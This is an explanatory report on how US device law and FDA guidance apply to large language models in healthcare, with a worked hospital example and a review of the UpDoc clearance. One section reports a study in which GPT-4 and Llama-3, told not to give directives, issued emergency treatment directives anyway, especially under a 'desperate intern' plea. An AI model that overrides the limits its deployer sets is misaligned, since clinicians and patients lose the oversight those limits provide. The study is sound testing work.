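# Rules and good practice for deploying large language models in healthcare, and where they fall short

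## Language models in healthcare and the layers of rules around them

A large language model (LLM) is a computer model that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and generates text in response to text. Many also handle images or speech. ChatGPT and Claude are products that run on LLMs. An LLM generates its answer piece by piece, choosing each piece based on how likely it is to follow the text before it. The same question can therefore produce different answers, and some answers are fluent but false. These false answers are called hallucinations.

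Most LLMs in healthcare started out as foundation models, which are general-purpose models on which many companies build different products. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, gave an example in a briefing for its outside advisers, *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024). One foundation model could underlie both a product that identifies tumour tissue in a biopsy image and a chatbot that discusses the image and the pathology report. Much of the legal difficulty arises because one company usually trains the foundation model and another sells the medical product. The company that trains the model generally does not intend it to be a medical device.

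### What people use them for, and how many do

Documentation scribes, also called ambient scribes, seem to have spread fastest. They listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, which the clinician corrects and signs. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (Yang, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) examines US hospitals that use records software from Epic, a large supplier. Of 2,784 such hospitals, 1,744 (62.6%) had adopted or were implementing at least one scribe in June 2025, according to a summary of the study in AcademicJobs' *What Is Ambient AI and How Does It Work in Hospitals?* That percentage doesn't apply to US hospitals in general, because Epic hospitals were only 42% of the 6,561 in the data. If no other hospital had a scribe, the national share would have been about 27%.

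Drafted replies are meant to help with a different problem, the large number of messages patients now send their doctors. The trade site HIT Consultant cites an analysis in which messages through patient portals rose 153% between 2020 and 2025. Software inside the record system drafts a reply, and a clinician reviews it before it is sent. Clinical decision support has a more direct role in medical decisions. It gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient's care, such as a list of possible diagnoses or a warning that two drugs interact.

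Patients also use chatbots without a clinician involved, often general-purpose ones that aren't sold as health products. William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University told an FDA advisory committee in 2025 that nearly a quarter of LLM users in one study had used a model for mental health, as MedTech Dive reported. A few companies have more recently begun using agents, which plan and carry out tasks over several steps, to treat patients. Limbic's agent, for example, delivers cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice. In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 19% of respondents said their healthcare organisations had implemented agents, but that figure includes agents for many purposes other than treatment.

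Insurers can use language models to help decide whether to pay for a treatment, though fewer than half of those in McKinsey's survey had implemented generative AI for any purpose. Hospitals use the models to bill and collect payment. HIT Consultant cites an industry survey in which 37% of health systems used generative AI for this, and 45% used some form of AI to work on denied claims.

Broader surveys report higher adoption, but their figures are less informative. The American Medical Association's 2026 survey found that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices, more than twice the earlier 38%, according to Health Data Management's *Clinicians increasingly turn to AI as timely relief for burdensome tasks*. The association polled 1,692 doctors, as Garewal (2026) notes in *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold*. The survey's definition of AI covers far more than language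 models, and one use is enough to count. The publisher Wolters Kluwer, which sells such tools, also reports a jump in *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing*, with the share of doctors who had never used AI at work falling from 43% in 2025 to 9% in 2026.

Adoption is lower when counted by hospital. In a 2024 survey of 2,174 US hospitals, reported in Becker's Hospital Review (*Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*), 31.5% had generative AI working inside the record system and another 24.7% planned to within a year. Clinicians also may not use the tools their hospitals license. A compilation of such surveys by the vendor IntuitionLabs lists 14% of health systems as having fully deployed scribes, and 15% of clinicians at Providence, a large health system, as using one on an ongoing basis. Most US doctors probably now use some AI tool at least occasionally, but routine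 use of any particular kind is patchy.

Consider a hospital that licenses one general-purpose model and puts it to four uses:

- (a) writing visit notes,
- (b) drafting replies to patients,
- (c) suggesting diagnoses to doctors,
- (d) running a symptom chatbot that patients use directly.

The supplier, the model and perhaps even the version are the same in all four. The rules are not.

### Four layers of rules

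Several layers of rules apply to medical LLMs, rather than a single law. Product law governs what manufacturers may sell. Data law governs what anyone handling patients' information may do with it, and anti-discrimination law addresses worse treatment of some groups of patients. Clinicians and institutions also have duties concerning the care itself. Voluntary standards describe good practice.

| Layer | Main US instruments | Who enforces them in the US | Who enforces the EU counterpart |
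|---|---|---|---|
| Product law | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | FDA | National device authorities; notified bodies (private assessors that states designate) check many devices before sale |
| Data and anti-discrimination law | HIPAA, the health privacy law; Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act | Office for Civil Rights in the health department; the Federal Trade Commission for many consumer apps | National data protection authorities; courts and equality bodies |
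| Duties of clinicians and institutions | State licensing rules, malpractice law, conditions for Medicare payment | State medical boards, courts, Medicare and accreditors | National professional bodies, health inspectorates and courts |
| Voluntary standards | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, ISO standards, guidance from professional societies | Nobody directly | Nobody directly |

A voluntary standard can still gain legal weight if a hospital writes it into a contract, a court treats it as evidence of what a careful hospital would have done, or a regulator accepts it as a way of meeting a legal requirement. Until then, there is no penalty for ignoring it.

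The layers also apply to different people. Device law mostly binds the manufacturer. Whether or not the scribe legally counts as a device, a doctor who relies on a bad note is responsible for the patient's care, and the hospital has to protect the recording. But only device law requires anyone in the US to show a regulator, before sale, that a medical product is safe and effective, so no US regulator has checked beforehand whether a product outside device law works.

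Many products fall outside the FDA's device rules, partly by design. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", with their makers sticking to administrative work and other functions that don't trigger device rules. Buyers then have to check the tools themselves. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at NYU, said in the same article that academic medical centres like hers scrutinise AI tools closely. She said vendors are responsible for keeping their products working well over time, but "that's not always happening."

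### Intended use and the product device law has in mind

Whether software is a medical device depends largely on its intended use, meaning what its maker says or shows it is for. The FDA's 2024 briefing defines this as the general purpose of the product or its function, judged by the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling. The evidence can be the maker's statements, the product's design, or the circumstances in which it is distributed. EU law uses the term "intended purpose" and ties it more closely to the maker's own label, instructions, sales material and clinical evaluation.

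Intended use can bring a product under device law. It also helps set the product's risk class, and therefore the evidence the regulator expects. The most common US route to market, 510(k) clearance, depends on intended use too, because a maker must say what its device is for before it can show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale.

A program that looks for one kind of fracture in wrist X-rays always takes a wrist X-ray as input and gives a yes or a no as output. The maker collects a few hundred images that resemble what hospitals will see, counts the program's errors, and submits the results together with the version that produced them. If the maker doesn't change the program, the same X-ray will get the same answer next year, and the results will still describe the program.

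Most authorised AI devices look something like that. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a June briefing for the US Congress, put the number on the FDA's list at about 1,450. IntuitionLabs counted 1,614 entries in the list's update of 4 September 2026. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* attributes 1,230 authorisations to radiology and 154 to cardiovascular devices, the second-largest group. These counts are approximate. The FDA finds devices for the list mainly by looking for AI terms in public summaries, so it can miss some, and it counts a device again when a new version receives its own authorisation.

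Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, analysed the 1,430 authorisations up to the end of 2025 and found that 96.2% came through the 510(k) route. They attribute radiology's lead partly to its large labelled sets of digital images and the well-defined task of classifying an image. A large number of authorisations does not establish that patients do better. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and publications and found only three devices with studies of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

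The US health department told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that none of the listed devices is generative. However, the consultancy Innolitics describes UpDoc, a tool for following up with patients between visits, as an FDA-cleared device that contains an LLM.

### Where a language model departs from that picture

Stated purpose is the first problem, because a foundation model has no particular medical purpose and a product built on one can function outside the purpose its maker gave it. The FDA's briefing gives the example of software that summarises a conversation between a patient and a clinician. If the software hallucinates, the summary may contain a new diagnosis that neither of them mentioned. The doctor then has something closer to a diagnostic opinion than the summary the maker intended. Such software is use (a) at the example hospital, which looks like the most clerical of the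 hospital's uses.

The boundary is even harder to draw in a conversation. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's account of a recent FDA discussion paper, notes that a chatbot may begin with general information and become more directive as the exchange goes on. A symptom chatbot could start by explaining what causes headaches and, ten messages later, tell the patient to stay at home. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports that, according to the FDA paper, adding advice to "talk to your doctor" may not make an output any less directive.

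The inputs have no natural limit either. A patient can type anything, in any order, and leave out an essential fact. The FDA's briefing describes a chatbot that takes free text, laboratory values and vital signs and produces a list of possible diagnoses from a combination that may never have come up during development. Testing on a representative sample requires knowing what the sample should represent. In a 2026 paper quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), the agency acknowledges that methods developed for "software with bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not be appropriate here, because the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test in practice.

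Variable outputs also make language models harder to test. One run shows whether the wrist program reads a given X-ray correctly, but a model that drafts replies to patients may answer a message well once and subtly worse the next time. A tester has to run the same case repeatedly and decide how much variation is tolerable. Because two differently worded replies may both be acceptable, someone has to write down what "acceptable" means before the test. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) argues that acceptance criteria should come from the product's design requirements, and criticizes the FDA's paper for not discussing how a maker should write those requirements for a generative device.

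According to the Congressional Research Service, US regulators evaluate a device at one point in time and expect it to stay largely unchanged in use. But a generative product can change when someone edits its prompts (the standing instructions it receives), the documents it retrieves, or the filters on its output. It can also change when the supplier of its foundation model updates the model. The product's maker may know little about what changed, since it often cannot see the model's training data or architecture. Older FDA guidance on off-the-shelf software already covers legal responsibility in this situation. A manufacturer that uses such software generally gives up control over the software's life cycle but remains responsible for the device's safety. Lenz adds that US quality rules require fresh verification when the design changes, but a generative product's performance may drift without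 a discrete change to trigger it.

Some of the ways LLMs break the old model look repairable. A buyer can insist on a fixed version and advance notice of updates, and Hall Render advises companies to review those contract terms. A maker can also agree a predetermined change control plan with the FDA, which lists future changes and their tests for the agency to approve in advance, although changes to a foundation model are hard to specify ahead of time. Narrowing the inputs is harder, because much of the product's usefulness comes from letting users type anything. A symptom chatbot that accepted only twenty fixed questions would be far easier to test, but it would hardly need an LLM.

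The FDA has not decided how it will handle any of this. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, came out on 18 August 2026 and is explicitly neither draft nor final guidance. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reported in *GenAI* that the paper had drawn more than 500 comments by November. The law firm Covington thinks formal policy could still be months or years away. Its alert, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), also notes that the paper does not say which generative functions are devices. For now, the example hospital has to answer that question under existing law, separately for each of its four uses.

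## Deciding whether a use is a medical device in the United States

US law classifies each function of a product separately, so a single product can contain both device and non-device functions. A function is a device if it meets the general definition of a device and doesn't fall under any of the exclusions that Congress wrote for software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Even then, the FDA may not intend to enforce the law against it.

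### The definition and the exclusions

Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Definitions; generally*, covers instruments, machines, implants and any "similar or related article", along with components and accessories. Such an article is a device if it meets any of these conditions:

- the official National Formulary or United States Pharmacopeia recognises it,
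- its intended use is to diagnose disease or other conditions, or to cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, in humans or animals,
- its intended effect is on the structure or any function of the body.

The article must also not achieve its main purpose through chemical action in or on the body, or depend on the body metabolising it. This separates devices from drugs. Whether a language model counts as a device depends almost entirely on the definition's words about diagnosis and treatment. The definition has no risk threshold.

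Section 520(o) excludes five kinds of software function from the definition of a medical device. The first is administrative support for a health facility, such as billing, appointment scheduling and admissions. The second is encouraging a healthy lifestyle, if the function is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The third is keeping electronic patient records equivalent to a paper chart. The fourth is storing or displaying test results with general information about them, unless the software is meant to interpret the results. The fifth is some clinical decision support.

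Congress allowed the health secretary to bring excluded software back under device regulation. The secretary must first find that a function is reasonably likely to have "serious adverse health consequences", publish a proposed order and take comments for at least 30 days. This power applies to the exclusions for records, data display and decision support, but not to those for administrative or wellness software.

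### The four criteria for decision support

The decision-support exclusion, section 520(o)(1)(E), has four criteria, and a function must meet all of them. In the numbering of the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), they are:

1. The maker does not intend the function to "acquire, process, or analyze" a medical image, a signal from an in vitro diagnostic device (a laboratory test, for example), or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system (such as the leads of an electrocardiogram).
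2. The maker intends it to display, analyse or print a patient's medical information, or medical information of other kinds (the statute's examples are peer-reviewed clinical studies and clinical practice guidelines).
3. The maker intends it to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about the prevention, diagnosis or treatment of a disease or condition.
4. The maker intends it to enable that professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", and does not intend the professional to "rely primarily" on any of them when making a diagnosis or treatment decision about an individual patient.

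Criteria 1 and 2 depend on a software function's inputs. The FDA counts a photograph as a medical image if software analyses it for a medical purpose, even if the person who took it had no such purpose. One blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. A model can therefore meet both criteria if it works from the radiologist's written report, but not if it analyses the scan itself. Many LLMs now accept images, and a vendor that invites doctors to attach them loses the exclusion for that function.

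Criterion 3 concerns the user and the form of the output. Lists of options qualify, whether ranked or unranked, but a "specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive" does not. Recommendations to patients or caregivers never qualify, and the FDA states that software functions offering them meet the definition of a device.

Criterion 4 is the hardest for a language model to meet. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm, what data they relied on and what their clinical studies found. It also recommends that the output include the relevant facts about the patient and flag missing inputs. One of its examples is software, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. This software is a device because the doctor can't tell what information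 it considered, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables influenced the recommendation.

Most products built on LLMs would do worse than the mammogram software, because the vendor often can't see the foundation model's training data. Any explanation the model writes for its answer is also generated text and may not reflect how it reached that answer. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) warns that the more of a "black box" software is to clinicians, the greater the risk that the FDA will call it a device. A product that retrieves a named, dated guideline and shows how the patient's findings match it has a much better case for not being a device.

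### What changed in January 2026

The FDA revised its guidance on decision support and on wellness products on 6 January 2026 without seeking public comment, as National Law Review (2026) reported. It reissued the decision-support guidance on 29 January with a minor correction and still listed that version as final in September. Neither document binds companies or the agency.

The main change concerns software that gives a single, specific output instead of a list of options, which the 2022 guidance treated as a device. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) notes that the agency dropped that language but kept the rule that a specific output fails Criterion 3, and calls the result "a bit confusing". The FDA has added a policy of enforcement discretion, meaning that it does not intend to enforce device law, even though the law applies, if "only one option is clinically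 appropriate" and the function otherwise meets the criteria. The function is still a device, and the FDA could withdraw the policy without any change in the statute. A vendor relying on the policy also has no authorisation to show a buyer.

The FDA gives several examples of software covered by its enforcement discretion. Software may recommend a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. It may offer a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". The radiology example is the closest to what language models do. Software uses a radiologist's findings to draft a summary for the report, including a specific diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines, and a professional reviews, revises and finalises it. The discretion no longer applies if the software also analyses the image, or if it bases the diagnosis on information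 that nobody can verify as coming from "well-understood and accepted sources". This sourcing requirement is hard to meet with a model trained on large amounts of unsorted text.

Time-critical uses remain devices. The correction of 29 January deleted leftover references to urgency from the description of Criterion 3, so urgency now counts mainly under Criterion 4, because a professional in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. The FDA adds that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An urgent recommendation doesn't qualify for the new discretion either, since the function must still meet the other criteria.

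FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) found no fundamental deregulatory shift, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) called the updates incremental. The law firms seem right about language models, since to avoid device regulation a vendor's software must still be for professionals who can review the basis for its recommendations.

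The FDA leaves some of the deciding terms undefined. It does not say who judges that only one option is clinically appropriate, or whether the maker must decide this in advance for the whole function. The same model may be used for one patient with a single plausible diagnosis and then for another with six. The FDA also gives no cutoff for "time-critical". Its enforcement discretion covers software that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant, but not software that predicts a cardiovascular event within 24 hours. Yet it also classes software that predicts hospitalisation for heart failure as time-critical, without giving a time horizon. The guidance mentions "AI/ML techniques" as one kind of method a maker might describe, but does not discuss language models or open-ended conversation.

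### The wider wellness policy

The statutory wellness exclusion covers only software unrelated to disease. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) goes further, stating that the agency does not intend to examine low-risk products that are only for general wellness. Makers may claim that these products help with sleep, stress or weight. They may also mention a chronic disease that lifestyle is well known to affect, if they say that the product "may help to reduce the risk of" the disease or "may help living well with" it. For example, the maker of a relaxation coaching app can mention migraine in this way. The policy does not cover a product that is claimed to treat an anxiety disorder.

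The 2026 revision mostly helps wearables. Products that estimate blood pressure, oxygen saturation or blood glucose with non-invasive sensors can now qualify if they meet a list of conditions. They may also suggest seeing a professional when a reading is outside the wellness range, if the message doesn't name a disease, call the reading abnormal or recommend treatment. A symptom chatbot that names possible conditions would break that limit.

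Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) warns that the policy introduces new ambiguities. For example, the FDA permits some mentions of disease but, a page later, rules out products whose labelling or interface includes "references to specific diseases". The second rule follows the passage on sensors and may apply only to them, but the FDA doesn't say so.

The policy's risk test also suits chatbots poorly, because their main danger is bad advice. The test is whether a product pierces the skin, sits inside the body, or involves something, such as a laser, that may be unsafe without specific controls. In its example of an exercise tracker, the FDA acknowledges the risk of inaccuracy but accepts it because the maker makes no claims about disease. The agency also notes that being covered by the policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective.

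### The example hospital's four uses

Use (a), writing visit notes, is probably not a device function as long as the software only records what the patient and doctor said. Documenting a visit is arguably neither diagnosis nor treatment, so the function may not meet the definition of a device. If it does, the records exclusion might apply, but only under three conditions. Professionals or people they supervise must have created, stored, transferred or reviewed the records. The records must be part of certified health information technology. The function must not be meant to interpret records for diagnosis or treatment. A separate scribe app may fail the certification condition, but it is still not a device if it doesn't meet the definition.

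The answer changes if the vendor adds a feature that proposes diagnoses from the conversation, because proposing diagnoses is decision support. A feature that analyzed the patient's voice for signs of illness would fail Criterion 1. The FDA lists software that diagnoses bronchitis from coughs or recited sentences as a device.

Whether use (b), drafting replies to patients, is a device depends on what the reply says. Offering a new appointment is administrative. A draft that responds to a worrying potassium result is closer to a recommendation, made to the clinician who reviews it. The nearest example in the guidance is software that collects possible care instructions, medication needs and follow-up steps to help a professional prepare discharge papers. That software is not a device if it also meets Criterion 4, and a draft reply could be excluded in the same way if the clinician can see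 the results and guidance behind it. A draft that only tells the patient to double a dose would be a treatment directive with no visible basis, which would make the software a device. If the hospital lets the software send replies without review, the recommendation goes straight to the patient and the exclusion no longer applies.

Small changes matter most in use (c), suggesting diagnoses to doctors. Suppose an adult comes to a clinic with a cough and a fever, and the model receives the symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results as text.

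| What the function does | Likely status | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the doctor a ranked list, with the findings and guidelines behind each entry | Not a device, if the doctor can really review the basis | Meets all four criteria |
| Gives the doctor the same list with no basis | Device | Fails Criterion 4 |
| Gives one diagnosis and its basis when the alternatives are highly improbable | Device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce | Fails only Criterion 3 |
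| Gives one diagnosis when several are plausible | Device | Fails Criterion 3; no discretion |
| Also reads the chest X-ray | Device | Fails Criterion 1 |
| Raises an alarm for possible sepsis | Device | Fails Criteria 3 and 4 |
| Shows the ranked list to the patient | Device | Fails Criterion 3 |

Use (d), the symptom chatbot, is a device and the easiest use to classify. Its users are patients, so careful wording can't bring it within the decision-support exclusion, and matching symptoms to conditions is too close to diagnosis for the wellness exclusion. The FDA has other policies under which it does not regulate some patient software, but the hospital would have to find one that covers the chatbot. If the chatbot also books appointments, the FDA can't regulate the booking function as a device, although it may consider how booking affects the safety of the chatbot's other functions.

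### Whether a prompt can keep a model within the exclusion

A vendor might try to keep use (c) out of device law by instructing the model to support the doctor's judgment and never to issue directives. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested such instructions on May and October 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3. They told the model that it was a decision-support tool without FDA authorisation, used in an outpatient office, and that it could support a professional's decisions but not replace or direct their judgment. They specifically warned it against giving directives in time-critical cases.

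Each model then received three requests. The first was for advice on preventive care for a hypothetical patient, and the second was for help with an emergency (cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, acute stroke or opioid overdose, depending on the specialty). The third was a plea from a "desperate intern" who didn't know what to do. The team ran each of the five scenarios five times, giving 25 answers per model for each request. They then repeated the procedure with a longer prompt containing 48 examples of device and non-device software from the FDA's 2022 guidance.

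| Share of answers that were device-like | GPT-4, rules only | GPT-4, rules and examples | Llama-3, rules only | Llama-3, rules and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care (final answers) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Desperate intern | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

Llama-3 also produced device-like advice in four of its preventive-care answers under the shorter prompt, then quickly replaced it with an apology. The examples in the longer prompt did not help overall, and Llama-3 did much worse with them when given the intern's plea. The team's 2024 preprint, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, contains the same results for the shorter prompt and lists only the May versions, so the longer prompt probably ran on the October versions. Part of the difference between the prompts could therefore come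 from changes to the models.

The team judged all the advice clinically appropriate, but their table lists aspirin among Llama-3's suggestions for anaphylaxis and opioid overdose, and aspirin treats neither.

The models failed in emergencies, where the exclusion isn't available anyway, and passed in routine prevention. The study did not test an ordinary, non-urgent diagnosis, the most important case for use (c). It also tried only two prompts, and both models are long out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. But written rules did not reliably control the form of the output, and that finding still matters to vendors. A vendor that depends on the exclusion could run the same test on its own product, using the 2026 guidance and some non-urgent cases.

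### Whether general-purpose chatbots are already devices

In the preprint, the team called the models' answers "noncompliant". The published paper calls them "device-like", which is more accurate, because a model that behaves like a device is legally a device only if someone intends it for medical use. Some researchers think general chatbots already meet that condition and that regulators are failing to enforce the law. Stephen Gilbert and colleagues argued in 2023 that chatbots giving medical advice need approval as devices. *A future role for health applications of large language models* (2024), by Freyer, Wiest and colleagues including Gilbert, argues that the future of these applications depends on regulators enforcing safety standards. It also explains that approval would be difficult because the models' outputs vary, are hard to explain and include hallucinations.

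The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), by Quincy Martin and Alex Peile, applies the argument to ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. Users can upload their health records, and OpenAI says the product will help them understand test results and prepare for appointments but is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment." Martin and Peile argue that people will use it for diagnosis anyway, that the FDA may look beyond a company's claims, and that releasing the product without guardrails against such use is a design choice that shows intent.

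Their premise about use is plausible, since OpenAI acknowledges that users routinely ask its original chatbot about health. But use alone doesn't establish intent. Weissman and colleagues show that a model can perform the functions of a medical device, and they say they measured this regardless of whether anyone intended or permitted it.

Martin and Peile are right about the kinds of evidence the FDA may consider. The federal regulation, eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, lets the agency look beyond what a company says about its product. Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use Could Affect Consumer* (2021) lists evidence that the FDA named when it last revised the rule, including marketing plans, directions to sales staff and the "well-known uses and abuses" of a product. So a disclaimer counts as evidence, but other evidence can outweigh it.

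How much weight the company's knowledge should carry is less clear. Under the regulation, the FDA may infer intent when a company knows that people use its product for a purpose it neither labels nor advertises. The FDA can't draw that inference from knowledge alone if it has already authorised the device or exempted it from premarket notification, and the use is by health care providers. This exception doesn't cover a chatbot that patients use and that the FDA has neither authorised nor exempted, which supports Martin and Peile's argument, although they don't make the point. Even so, the regulation doesn't require the FDA to infer intent from knowledge. If knowledge were always enough, a search engine would be a device too, because its operator knows that people look up symptoms.

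The weakest step in the argument is inferring intent from missing guardrails. A general-purpose model answers medical questions for largely the same reason it answers questions about tax or cooking. The features OpenAI chose to build are better evidence of intent. A feature that takes in someone's records and helps them understand their test results looks a lot like interpretation, and the data-display exclusion does not cover functions meant to interpret results. The decision-support exclusion does not cover functions meant for patients.

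Chatbot makers can reply that Congress made intended use the test, and that they neither market their models for diagnosis nor claim the models are fit for it. Weissman and colleagues themselves write that most LLMs escape FDA regulation because they carry disclaimers. Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety* says that such tools would probably be devices if companies marketed them for clinical decisions. These statements describe current practice accurately but don't show that it is legally correct, because the FDA can decline to act against a product that is a device, as it now does with some software that gives a single recommendation.

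A bare general-purpose model with an honest disclaimer is probably not a device, unless the FDA decides to rely on the supplier's knowledge of how people use it. A health-branded product that explains users' own test results is much harder to keep outside the definition. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper does not settle the matter.

The example hospital can't rely on its supplier's disclaimer. Under the same regulation, a product's intended uses can change after its maker sells it, and a packer, distributor or seller who intends a different use must supply labelling for that use. The regulation doesn't mention hospitals that configure a model for their own patients, so it is unclear whether the example hospital would take on a manufacturer's duties. But whoever offers patients the symptom chatbot in use (d) has given it a medical purpose, even if the company that trained the model never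 did.

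## Getting a generative device authorised by the FDA

The symptom chatbot in use (d) needs FDA authorisation before it is offered to patients, unless one of the agency's enforcement policies covers it. The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) and Class III (high risk). The route to market depends mainly on the device's class and on whether a similar device is already on sale.

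### The three routes

Most makers take the 510(k) route, in which they compare their product with a device already on sale, called the predicate. Both products must have the same intended use. Their technology can differ if the differences raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness and the maker's data show the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. This route is the quickest, with a target of 90 days of FDA review, and often needs no clinical trial. But a language model that does something no authorised device does cannot take this route, because it has no predicate.

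The De Novo route is for low- and moderate-risk devices of a new type. The maker must show that the rules for all devices, plus special controls that the FDA writes for the new type, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. The FDA aims to complete its review in 150 days and usually wants more evidence than for a 510(k). A successful De Novo creates a category that competitors can use as a predicate, so the first company pays for evidence that helps later ones. That may be one reason why "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," as the lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive.

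Premarket approval is the route for Class III devices. The maker has to prove safety and effectiveness with evidence about its own device, normally including clinical trials, and needs further approval for later changes that affect either. This route gives buyers the strongest evidence, and competitors can't use the approved device as a predicate. It would suit a product badly if the supplier of its foundation model replaced the model every few months.

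Use (d) would probably need a De Novo request, because it has no obvious predicate. A version that ordered emergency treatment by itself might be Class III.

Companies also announce "breakthrough" designations, which are easy to mistake for authorisations. The FDA grants them to devices that could treat or diagnose life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions more effectively. The maker gets priority review and more contact with reviewers, but still has to complete one of the three authorisation routes. RecovryAI, for example, holds a designation for an assistant that supports patients recovering from surgery, and Modella AI holds one for a tool that analyses pathology images and clinical data.

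### Agreeing changes in advance

A maker normally needs a new 510(k) for a major change to a device's intended use, or for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan avoids some of these submissions. It lists the expected changes, the tests for each and the results needed to pass, and the FDA reviews it with the device. The maker can later make a listed change without a new 510(k), as long as it follows the plan.

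Under the clearance letter for UpDoc, a diabetes app, the maker needs a new 510(k) if it departs from its plan for changing the device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness (FDA, 2025, published with the company's own summary). Failing to submit one violates device law. The maker must also review and document every change under its quality system, whether or not the plan lists it. The first such plans date from about 2020, according to Covington, several years before Congress authorised them.

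### What the FDA cleared in UpDoc

FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* (K253281) describes UpDoc, a prescription app for adults with type 2 diabetes who take insulin. A clinician uses a web portal to enter the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, by typing, by talking or through a connected meter. The software computes the next dose from the clinician's plan and gives the patient instructions.

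The predicate was d-Nav, an earlier insulin dose calculator made by Hygieia. The FDA found that the two devices had the same intended use, users and settings. UpDoc's summary lists the main differences as data entry by voice and chat, the use of symptom reports and a locking feature. If a patient reports a symptom that the clinician's plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. The FDA received the submission on 29 September 2025 and cleared the device 85 days later, on 23 December.

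The decision summary lists both clinical studies and non-clinical performance as "Not applicable". The non-clinical entry probably doesn't mean that nobody tested the software, because the office that handled the file reviews laboratory tests and usually uses that heading for matters such as a test's precision. The company submitted software requirements, test protocols, a risk analysis and cybersecurity documents. It also submitted usability studies in which patients and clinicians carried out the critical tasks, and the FDA concluded that they could do so without errors that might compromise safety.

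However, the FDA's summary doesn't give the number of participants in those studies or an error rate for the conversations. If a patient says "115" and the agent records 150, even a perfect dosing algorithm will calculate from the wrong number.

The FDA also cleared a change control plan with six categories:

- **Default values and clinical definitions**, including the maximum insulin dose that a clinician can configure.
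- **Insulin products**, such as newly approved formulations.
- **Dosing features**, such as sliding scales and adjustments for meals.
- **The interface**, including Spanish or Mandarin versions.
- **Sources of data**, such as a new glucose monitor or Apple's health app, and new ways of entering it.

The sixth category is hard to find because the summary mentions six but numbers only five. The summary's last entry, additional input modes such as voice commands, appears under data input.

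Each change must pass all the automated tests. The dosing logic must stay deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same dose, and imported data must match manually entered values exactly. No category covers replacing a language model, so the company would have to judge under the ordinary rule whether that change needed a new 510(k). The plan treats adding a language as an interface change, which makes sense for menus but less so for a conversational agent, whose accuracy may differ between English and Mandarin.

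### Whether any generative device has authorisation

The company itself announced on 25 June 2026 that UpDoc was the first cleared medical software to use patient-facing LLMs, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*. But the decision summary doesn't contain the words "language model", and the health department's position, as noted earlier, is that no authorised device is generative.

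Both statements can be true. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains that the language model in UpDoc handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm sets the dose. According to the law firm Katten, the FDA's paper defines a generative device as one in which generative AI is "integral" to the output or functionality. The agency may have decided that UpDoc's model isn't integral because it doesn't choose the dose, but it does not seem to have given its reason. A patient who speaks to the app might well think the conversation is integral.

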